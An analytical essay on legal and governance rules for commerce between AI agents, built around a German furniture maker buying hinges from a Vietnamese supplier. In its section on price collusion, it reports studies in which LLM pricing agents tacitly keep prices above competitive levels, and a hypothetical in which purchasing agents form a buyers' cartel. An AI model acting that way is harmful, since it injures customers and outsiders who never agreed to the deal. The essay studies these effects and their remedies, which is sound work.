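In ADRP's sample order, silence counts as approval, so the seller gets paid if the buyer doesn't complain in time. That works for the steel-price file, which the agent can check within seconds, but it works badly for the hinges. If delivery means the handover to a carrier in Haiphong, the 14 days for complaints will end while the container is still at sea. Under the CISG, the buyer can wait to inspect the goods until they arrive. The firms could fix this by starting the period when the container reaches the furniture maker.

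Agents also make it easy to file too many complaints. A program can write a thousand plausible ones in a minute, and each takes up someone else's time. ADRP's fees help, and Stone suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. But if 1% of the files a company buys are faulty, half of its justified complaints would exceed the limit. Read literally, the limit would also prevent a company with fewer than 200 transactions in 30 days from filing any dispute. A fairer limit would count only rejected complaints and allow every company a few of those.

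## Can shared rules stay neutral between different values and laws?

A limit on the number of complaints favours sellers if it is low and buyers if it is high, even though it looks like a technical setting. Other interaction rules have similar effects, so no set of them is completely neutral. Firms with different aims can still follow the same few rules, and this may be all that trade between agents needs. But states also enforce some of their own values through laws that no contract can exclude.

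### The case for thin rules

The case for a small set of shared rules has three premises:

1. People disagree about values, and the disagreement lasts.
2. They can still agree on conventions for dealing with each other.
3. Such conventions prevent conflict at a lower cost than a consensus on values would.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI in general. It uses the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large quilt. The patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches between them are conventions, institutions and negotiation.

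For the first premise, they reject the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. Fairness, for example, can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and education hasn't removed these differences. The hinge order requires only the weaker premise that people won't agree by 1 March, even if they eventually would.

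The second premise, that parties can follow the same rules without sharing values, is the easiest to defend. Drivers with different philosophies obey the same traffic lights, and legislators who disagree on most issues follow the same procedure to pass laws. Leibo and colleagues point out that people can follow a rule because they consider it legitimate, fear punishment, profit from it or are used to it. The supplier might honour the expiry time of its offer out of honesty, or only because the marketplace would otherwise exclude it.

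The third premise has less direct support, since nobody has measured what it would take to reach a consensus on values. In one useful example, the CISG's drafters agreed that a firm that pays late owes interest, but they couldn't agree on how to set the rate, partly because some legal traditions forbid interest. They left the rate out, and the treaty went ahead.

Philosophers disagree about how stable such arrangements are. John Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), defended a "modus vivendi", in which people with rival ways of life share institutions for the sake of peace without agreeing on the principles behind them. John Rawls had argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a modus vivendi is fragile because either side may abandon it once it becomes strong enough. He hoped that people would support the same political principles for different moral reasons. Gray's standard seems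 sufficient for the hinge trade as long as a firm would lose more than it gained by breaking the rules. Rawls's worry applies to a buyer or marketplace so large that others would lose too much by excluding it.

### How values get into the rules

Keeping promises and acting in good faith are themselves values. Leibo and colleagues accept a broader version of this objection. They use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, which belongs to a particular culture, and "thin" principles, which are meant to apply everywhere. They argue that supposedly thin principles always contain assumptions from some thick tradition. Their paper therefore supports shared conventions but not the claim that these are neutral.

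A rule can require less agreement if it describes conduct instead of motives. A firm that considers promises sacred and one that only fears losing its deposit can both meet a requirement to deliver by 1 March. Lawyers from different traditions disagree about what "good faith" requires, so "an offer stays open until the time stated in it" is a better candidate for a minimal rule than "bargain in good faith".

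Drafters may also mistake local habits for necessities. In German commercial practice, a business that stays silent after receiving a letter confirming a deal can be bound by the letter's terms. A German drafter might consider this common sense, but under the CISG, the UN convention on international sales contracts, silence alone isn't acceptance.

Rules may change what people value. In the comments on an online version of Leibo and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that rational people can have any values, so nobody needs to agree on them. The reply was that conventions, norms and institutions cause people's values. If so, a protocol with fields for price and delivery but none for working conditions could gradually lead buyers to ignore working conditions. Optional fields would reduce this effect, but someone would still have to choose the defaults.

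A further objection is that procedures favour firms with better agents and lawyers. Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect, and considered the latter impracticable. A one-hour deadline for rejecting a mistaken order applies equally to everyone, but a large company with staff on duty at night can meet it more easily than a workshop with six employees. In some experiments, stronger models already get better prices, and a thin rule would not change that. The workshop would probably be worse off with no rules, because the larger firm could then dictate terms. Designers can also choose a version of a rule that is easier for weaker firms to follow, such as a deadline of two working days.

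The most serious objection is that two firms can follow every shared rule and still harm outsiders, who never agreed to the rules. A rule against harming outsiders wouldn't solve this, because people disagree about what counts as harm. If cheap Vietnamese hinges put a German workshop out of business, its owner may call that harm, while the furniture maker that buys the hinges calls it competition. Legislatures and courts have a better claim to decide such questions than protocol designers do.

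### What firms can choose and what they can't

German courts use the EU's Rome I Regulation to decide which country's law governs a contract. Under article 3, the firms can choose the law themselves, even that of a country with no connection to the deal. The furniture maker and the supplier could pick Swiss law as a compromise. If they don't choose, the law of the seller's country normally applies, so Vietnamese law would cover whatever the CISG leaves out. They have to choose the law of a state, so if they name a protocol's rules instead, a German court will treat those rules as ordinary contract terms under whichever national law applies.

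Mandatory law limits this freedom, because it applies whatever the parties have agreed. Two German firms with a purely German deal can't avoid Germany's mandatory rules by choosing Swiss law. International deals are freer, but article 9 preserves "overriding" rules, which a country regards as crucial for protecting public interests such as its political, social or economic organisation. A German court always applies Germany's own overriding rules. It may also consider those of the country where a firm has to perform the contract, if they make performance illegal. If Vietnam banned the export of certain steel goods, for example, a German court could consider the ban even if Swiss law governed the contract. Arbitration doesn't reliably avoid such rules, because courts can refuse to enforce awards that violate public policy.

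### Sanctions, data and supply chains

EU sanctions forbid the furniture maker from making money available, directly or indirectly, to anyone on the EU's list. Its software can check the supplier's name and registration number against the list in under a second. But sanctions can also cover a company that a listed person controls, perhaps through a relative who holds the shares. A match on a common name such as Nguyen proves little, so a person has to investigate it.

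Sanctions lists aren't neutral. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies from complying with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that this prohibition applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to comply. A protocol that required every agent to apply the US list could cause a German company to break EU law.

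The order also contains personal data if the mandate names the purchasing manager. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, companies can freely send such data to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Vietnam isn't one of them, so the furniture maker would normally rely on standard contract clauses and assess whether Vietnamese law undermines them. An agent can check that the signed clauses exist, but the assessment takes legal judgement. Vietnam also has its own rules for personal data that leaves the country. Sending less personal data makes both sets of rules easier to follow. A credential could show that the signer is a purchasing manager without giving a name, although a code that can be traced back to the manager may still count as personal data.

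Supply-chain laws introduce values that the two firms might have preferred to leave out. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act of 2021 requires large companies to look for risks such as child labour at their suppliers and to take appropriate measures. A smaller furniture maker may face questions about these risks from a large retailer that sells its wardrobes. From December 2027, an EU regulation will also ban products made with forced labour. The supplier's agent can send an audit certificate, and the furniture maker's agent can check that it is current and covers the right factory, but neither agent can tell whether the auditor spoke to the workers without their manager present.

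### A chair for a private customer

Consumer law gives the parties even less choice. Suppose a woman in Stuttgart tells her shopping agent to buy a chair for 80 euros, and it picks a web shop in Hanoi whose terms specify Vietnamese law. Under article 6 of Rome I, she keeps the protection of Germany's mandatory consumer rules if the shop directs its business at Germany. She can then return the chair within 14 days of receiving it without giving a reason, a right the furniture maker does not have for its hinges.

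Software can easily apply a 14-day period, but it is harder to determine whether the shop directs its business at Germany. Courts consider evidence such as the site's language, its currency and the countries it delivers to. This question matters more with AI agents, because an agent that reads Vietnamese can find shops that never sought German customers, and its user may lose the protection of German law without noticing. A careful shopping agent would warn the user before paying.

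### Prices that rise without an agreement

Price collusion may be the most important way for agents to harm outsiders while following every shared rule. Suppose several suppliers use agents to sell hinges to furniture makers, and the agents can see each other's past quotes. If each agent predicts that the others will respond to any price cut by cutting their own prices, they may all keep prices high. The furniture makers then pay too much, even though every sale has a valid mandate, a signed order and an on-time delivery.

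In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't otherwise communicate. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest colluding. GPT-4 agents, tested in December 2023 and January 2024, charged more than the competitive price. In February 2026, the researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 for a monopolist. Newer models could do better or worse.

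Concerns about price wars in the agents' plans contributed to the high prices. When Fish and colleagues reset a run and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a higher price. Small differences in the instructions also affected prices. GPT-4 agents charged less if their prompt mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales, though still more than the competitive price.

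The effect depends heavily on the competitors. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The last column of the table shows what the same percentages would add to the hinge order if the competitive price were 2 euros.

| Sellers' agents | Price above competitive level | Extra cost of 20,000 hinges |
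|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | €8,800 |
| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% | €8,400 |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% | €4,000 |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% | €2,800 |
| Three patient agents | 36% | €14,400 |
| Four patient agents | 11% | €4,400 |
| Five patient agents | 3% | €1,200 |

With two patient sellers, the order would cost 48,800 euros and exceed the purchasing agent's limit. Attracting more suppliers helps, but apparently only once there are at least four. Using models of different sizes hardly helps, because the smaller model tends to follow the larger one's price.

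The way a company runs its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that set a new price every round from a full record of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only periodically decided how often to charge each price, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An authority that inspects only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

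Pricing algorithms may encourage collusion less when people stay involved. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found only limited evidence that an algorithm encouraged collusion when participants could choose whether to use it. Participants often overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. This is less reassuring for unsupervised agents that sell around the clock.

### Evidence from petrol stations

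Fuel markets provide evidence from real sales, although the software there mostly predates today's language models. German petrol stations have to report their prices, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise a study they did with two colleagues, which inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in their pricing. Adoption raised margins by about 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them had adopted it, compared with areas where none had. In the published version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*), margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted the software.

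After adoption, stations in such areas became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This pattern fits the theory that quick retaliation discourages price cuts. It doesn't prove that anyone intended to collude, and Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that the companies had broken the law.

Sharing data can have a similar effect. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a study of seven years of petrol prices in Melbourne. Large retailers coordinated through a private data-sharing platform, and market margins rose by about 30%. A marketplace that shows every selling agent its rivals' quotes could create the same conditions in the hinge market.

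### When coordination is illegal

Competition law in the EU and the US prohibits agreements and other coordination between companies, but generally lets each company adapt to its rivals' public prices. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that independently adopts pricing software wouldn't violate most countries' competition laws. If the hinge suppliers' agents only watch each other and keep prices high, the furniture maker may therefore have no claim.

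This changes when agents message each other. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes hypothetical purchasing agents that agree among themselves to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. If several furniture makers' agents agreed to pay at most 1.90 euros a hinge, they would have formed a buyers' cartel. A company would struggle to defend itself by saying that nobody had told its agent to do so. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned in a May 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

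A marketplace's own messages can also create liability. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian travel-booking platform sent travel agencies a message about capping discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that if an agency knew of the message, courts could presume it had taken part in the coordination unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting. If such a message reached only a company's AI agent, a court would also have to decide whether the company knew of it.

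California has tightened its law on shared pricing software. Since January 2026, the law has covered any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices, according to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*. Such a method is illegal to use as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade. In June, drivers relied on this law in a proposed class action against fuel retailers including Marathon and Circle K (Rico, 2026, *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*). They allege that the retailers coordinated prices through software from the British company Kalibrate. In a report republished by Consumer Watchdog, Kalibrate says its technology is lawful. Even if the drivers win, the decision may not cover two suppliers whose separate agents only react to each other.

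Telling agents not to collude is only a partial remedy. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three measures on agents that used DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding another active seller worked best. A protocol can include a warning, but the threat of damages is real only if an authority or court can impose them.

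### What a protocol can carry

Software can handle the parts of mandatory law that depend on a list, a date or a document, but people still have to judge motives, hidden relationships and whether a measure is appropriate.

| Mandatory rule | What agents can check or exchange | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Names and registration numbers on the applicable list | Hidden control, doubtful matches, conflicting lists |
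| Data transfers | Signed clauses, a limit on personal data in messages | Whether foreign law undermines the clauses |
| Supply-chain duties | A current certificate for the right factory | Whether the audit is credible and the measures are appropriate |
| Consumer withdrawal | The buyer's country, the delivery date, a 14-day period | Whether the shop directs its business at that country |
| Competition law | Sealed quotes, no messages to rivals about future prices | Whether similar prices result from coordination |

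A protocol could offer a common format for these conditions without prescribing their content. The furniture maker's agent would name the law, the check it requires and whose confirmation it accepts. An agent that didn't recognise a condition would stop and ask a person, much as AP2 treats an unknown spending limit as failed. The protocol wouldn't need a position on whose sanctions are just, but a supplier could still find German buyers too much trouble and sell elsewhere.

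In competition law, even rules that are easy to check can have the wrong effect. The University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* describes an Australian antitrust case after which one large fuel retailer lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Prices then rose, the opposite of what the authority intended. Germany's recent "12 o'clock" rule for petrol stations replaced seven or eight daily price peaks with a single one at noon. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* reports that retail margins rose by 6 cents, but its data from about 15,000 stations cover only two weeks before and after the change, which is too short to show the lasting effect. A marketplace that plans to hide suppliers' quotes from each other should therefore test this on some products first and compare the prices buyers pay.

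## Who writes the rules, and why would firms and states adopt them?

A marketplace can impose a rule on its own users, but two firms that deal with each other outside it need rules from someone else. Companies, engineers and governments are writing such rules, but so far none of them can bind both the furniture maker and the supplier.

### Industry, engineers and governments

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. On 22 October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations and added projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, which brought its total to ten projects, including MCP and A2A. Members don't have to use any of them, and a supplier that ignores A2A loses only the customers whose agents depend on that protocol.

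The IETF has decades of experience with standards that competitors share, but its work on agents is at an early stage. The IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced a group on how bots can identify themselves to websites. An IETF charter for work on how agents find each other gives December 2027 as the target date for a protocol.

In July 2026, engineers met in Vienna to discuss whether to form a broader group on agent communication. According to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), they favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. 137 people offered to write or review documents, but only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. The show of hands wasn't binding, and the chairs acknowledged that the IETF can't direct the work on MCP or A2A.

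The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's formats, has a community group on agent protocols. The group met on 5 November 2025 (W3C mailing-list archive, 2025). Community groups can publish proposals but not official W3C standards.

The US government works mainly through NIST, which launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards and US influence in international standards bodies, and NIST's identity project is part of the same effort. By October, NIST had joined the Agentic AI Foundation. Private companies have to follow NIST's guidance only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

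China has a more centralised plan. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes the country's first national standard for connecting AI agents, which became public in June 2026. The standard has seven parts and provides for a single identity management framework for all agents. Most Chinese national standards are formally voluntary, but regulators and state-owned buyers can require them.

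UNCITRAL writes treaties and model laws, which bind nobody until states join or enact them. Its latest annual session ended on 10 July 2026. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by a Russian legal research centre that attended as an observer, reports these decisions on digital trade:

- Delegates supported further work on combining UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce into one.
- They told the secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and others on model terms for automated contracting.
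- They scheduled a joint meeting in November with the Hague Conference on Private International Law, which deals with questions such as whose law applies across borders. Its topics were digital platforms, digital payments and the use of digital assets as collateral.
- They postponed a model law on decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on blockchain software, until other digital projects are complete.

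### Choosing between two standards

Suppose the furniture maker's software uses standard A and the supplier's uses standard B. Either would work for the hinge order, but each firm prefers its own because switching costs money. If they use different standards, their agents can't make a deal. In the table, the first number is the furniture maker's payoff and the second is the supplier's.

| | Supplier uses A | Supplier uses B |
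|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Furniture maker uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Once both firms use the same standard, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody has to enforce the choice, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

The difficulty is agreeing on a standard in the first place. If the firms choose independently, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its own favourite 60% of the time. They match in 48% of cases and average 1.2 points each, less than the 2 points either would get by accepting the other's favourite. A standards body could raise each firm's average to 2.5 points just by tossing a coin to choose the standard.

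A large buyer can settle the matter for everyone. Let p be the share of the supplier's sales that go to buyers using A. On average, the supplier gets 2p points from adopting A and 3(1 − p) from adopting B, so A is at least as good if

2p ≥ 3(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.6

If p is 40%, the supplier stays with B. If a retail chain that accounts for another 30% of sales moves to A, p rises to 70% and the supplier switches. The supplier's other customers then have more reason to switch too.

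Cloud companies can have the same effect. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud services, so their customers don't have to add it themselves. Payment networks can go further by changing the incentives, as the card industry did when it introduced chips. Visa joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

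A large platform can also draw trade away from shared protocols, as Meta's Muse has done by ordering through stores' ordinary web pages.

### Gateways between standards

A gateway is software that translates between standards, so firms have less need to choose the same one. If using a gateway lowers each firm's payoff by 0.5 points, both can keep their preferred standard and get 2.5. Neither has reason to switch to the other's standard, which would bring only 2. If the gateway lowers each payoff by 1.5 points, they get 1.5 and would still do better with a common standard, but the deal can go ahead without one.

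Gateways work best when there are few standards. Ten standards would need 45 two-way translators if each pair had its own, but only ten if each standard had one to a common format. That format would itself be a standard. A participant in the Vienna meeting complained that dozens of agent frameworks already need custom connections of this kind.

The Agentic AI Foundation hosts two gateway projects. Agent Router connects applications to models and MCP tools, while agentgateway also connects agents (Agentic AI Foundation, *Projects*). In *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration*, Cui (2026) proposes gateways that would also reconcile two organisations' policies and collect records from both.

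Signed orders are harder to translate than ordinary messages, because the supplier's signature no longer matches once a gateway has rewritten the order. The gateway can sign the new version, but the furniture maker then has to trust the gateway as well as the supplier. Keeping the original order as evidence would help. A gateway also can't translate a spending limit or delivery condition that has no equivalent in the other standard.

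### Platform terms, standards and model laws

A rule can come to apply to the two firms through a platform's terms, a voluntary standard or a law based on a UNCITRAL model. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| | Platform terms | Voluntary standards | Model laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | High: days or weeks | Medium: months or years | Low: years or decades |
| Reach | Every user of one platform, in any country | Any firm that adopts them | Firms subject to the law of a state that enacts them |
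| Enforceability | High against users, none against outsiders | Low unless a contract or law requires them | High, but courts are slow and expensive |
| Accountability | Low: the operator decides | Medium: discussions are often open, but votes may not be | High: governments negotiate and legislatures decide |

Platform operators can write rules quickly because they need nobody else's approval. They can also suspend a user or hold back money without going to court. Speakers at a UNCITRAL colloquium in February 2026 compared the rule-making power of large platforms with that of public authorities, according to UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on digital platforms and private law* (2026). Users seldom read or understand the terms, which operators often change on their own. As one remedy, China's 2019 e-commerce law requires marketplace operators to write their rules openly and fairly and to consult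 on changes, but compliance has proved difficult to check.

Voluntary standards can connect rival platforms. A2A went from release to version 1.0 in 11 months, which is quick for a standard. But if the supplier falsely claims to follow A2A, the furniture maker has no remedy under A2A itself. It needs a contract that requires compliance, or a marketplace that excludes agents that fail a test.

Model laws matter most when a rule has to affect people who never signed a contract. For example, an electronic bill of lading can entitle its holder to claim a cargo. Firms trading these documents used to rely on a platform's rulebook to make them legally effective among its users. UNCITRAL reports that its Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records has reduced this need, because the law can give the documents effect. Platforms still use rulebooks to divide liability.

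States also have less of a coordination problem than firms choosing a message format. If Vietnam enacted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, its courts would have clearer rules for deals under Vietnamese law whether or not Germany did the same. Vietnam could also change parts that didn't suit it, though too many changes across states would defeat the purpose of a common model. The larger obstacle may be that legislators have little reason to hurry while agents make few deals and even fewer of those deals end up in court.

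### Who gets a vote?

Large US companies have the most influence in the Agentic AI Foundation. Its eight top-level members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists a fee of $350,000 for this level. Membership at this level guarantees a board seat and is closed to newcomers. The next level costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for a shared seat.

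*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that each of the eight companies also has a representative on the committee that reviews new projects. Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon Web Services. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, and members at every level can join the working groups, including one on agentic commerce. This openness makes it harder for the eight companies to favour themselves unnoticed, but they still decide which projects the foundation accepts.

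A hinge workshop with fewer than 100 employees would pay $10,000 to join, including its Linux Foundation membership. That is roughly what it earns on two orders like the furniture maker's, and it would also need someone to attend the meetings. Nonprofits, universities and government bodies such as NIST can join for free but can't vote.

The Agentic AI Foundation announced in September that the Gates Foundation would bring the needs of underserved communities into its work. That may improve designs, but input from a US charity doesn't give the people affected a vote. Smaller countries can have more influence at UNCITRAL, where governments take part directly. Vietnam, for example, coordinated the UN resolution on automated contracting. Even there, a country that can't spare specialists for repeated meetings will have little effect on the text.

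### Rival standards from the US and China

If the US and China adopt incompatible standards, a Vietnamese supplier that sells to both may have to support two systems. If the second system cost 5,000 euros a year and each order earned a profit of 4,000 euros, the supplier would need two extra orders a year to cover the cost. Large exporters could easily afford both systems, but small ones might have to choose one.

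The industry is only partly divided, though. Alibaba, Ant Group and Huawei belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, and employees of Huawei, Alibaba and China Mobile presented the IETF proposal in Vienna with colleagues from Nokia and Cisco. Companies from both countries therefore have some interest in formats that work everywhere.

Different identity rules could cause a more lasting split than different message formats. A gateway can rename a field, but it can't register a foreign company's agent in a national identity system. If China requires registration and doesn't recognise foreign credentials, the furniture maker may need a Chinese partner to deal with agents there.

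### Drafts that look like standards

Many proposals for agents are only Internet-Drafts. Cui's gateway proposal, for example, was a first version by a single author, had a placeholder instead of a working group's name, and was due to expire on 15 August 2026. According to its notice, such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". It still carries the IETF's name and defines the capitalised "MUST" and "SHALL" used in finished internet standards.

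A supplier may build its software around an IETF draft that the author later changes or abandons. Before relying on a draft, the supplier should check whether it has expired and whether a working group has adopted it. Even a published document may not be a standard, because the IETF's document series also includes texts that are only informational.

Lists of supporters can be misleading too. More than 150 organisations back A2A, but a company can back a protocol without using it for purchases. Counting completed deals between different companies' agents would measure adoption better.

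### The case for waiting

Standardising now could lock in poor designs. Suppose both firms already use standard A, and a later standard would give them 4 points each if both switched. A firm that switches alone gets 0, so both may stay with A even though they would gain by switching together.

The debate in Vienna suggests that some designs are still unsettled. Supporters proposed a session layer to keep track of a long interaction even if someone paused it or an agent lost its connection. Five days later, the new version of MCP removed its own sessions. The two kinds of session differ, and one participant considered MCP's difficulties a reason to build the new layer. But engineers still disagree about what a session is, so it's probably too early to standardize the details.

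Stephen Farrell, who took part in the meeting, suggested waiting for others to produce a proof of concept and then filling the gaps. Another participant argued that the apparent fragmentation may just be early experimentation. If so, several competing designs are useful, because their failures show what a standard needs.

Waiting also gives large platforms more time to write their own terms, which businesses will find hard to leave once they have built their systems around them. The case for delay is much stronger for sessions than for rules such as naming the company that owes the money, because naming the company depends very little on how its agent works.
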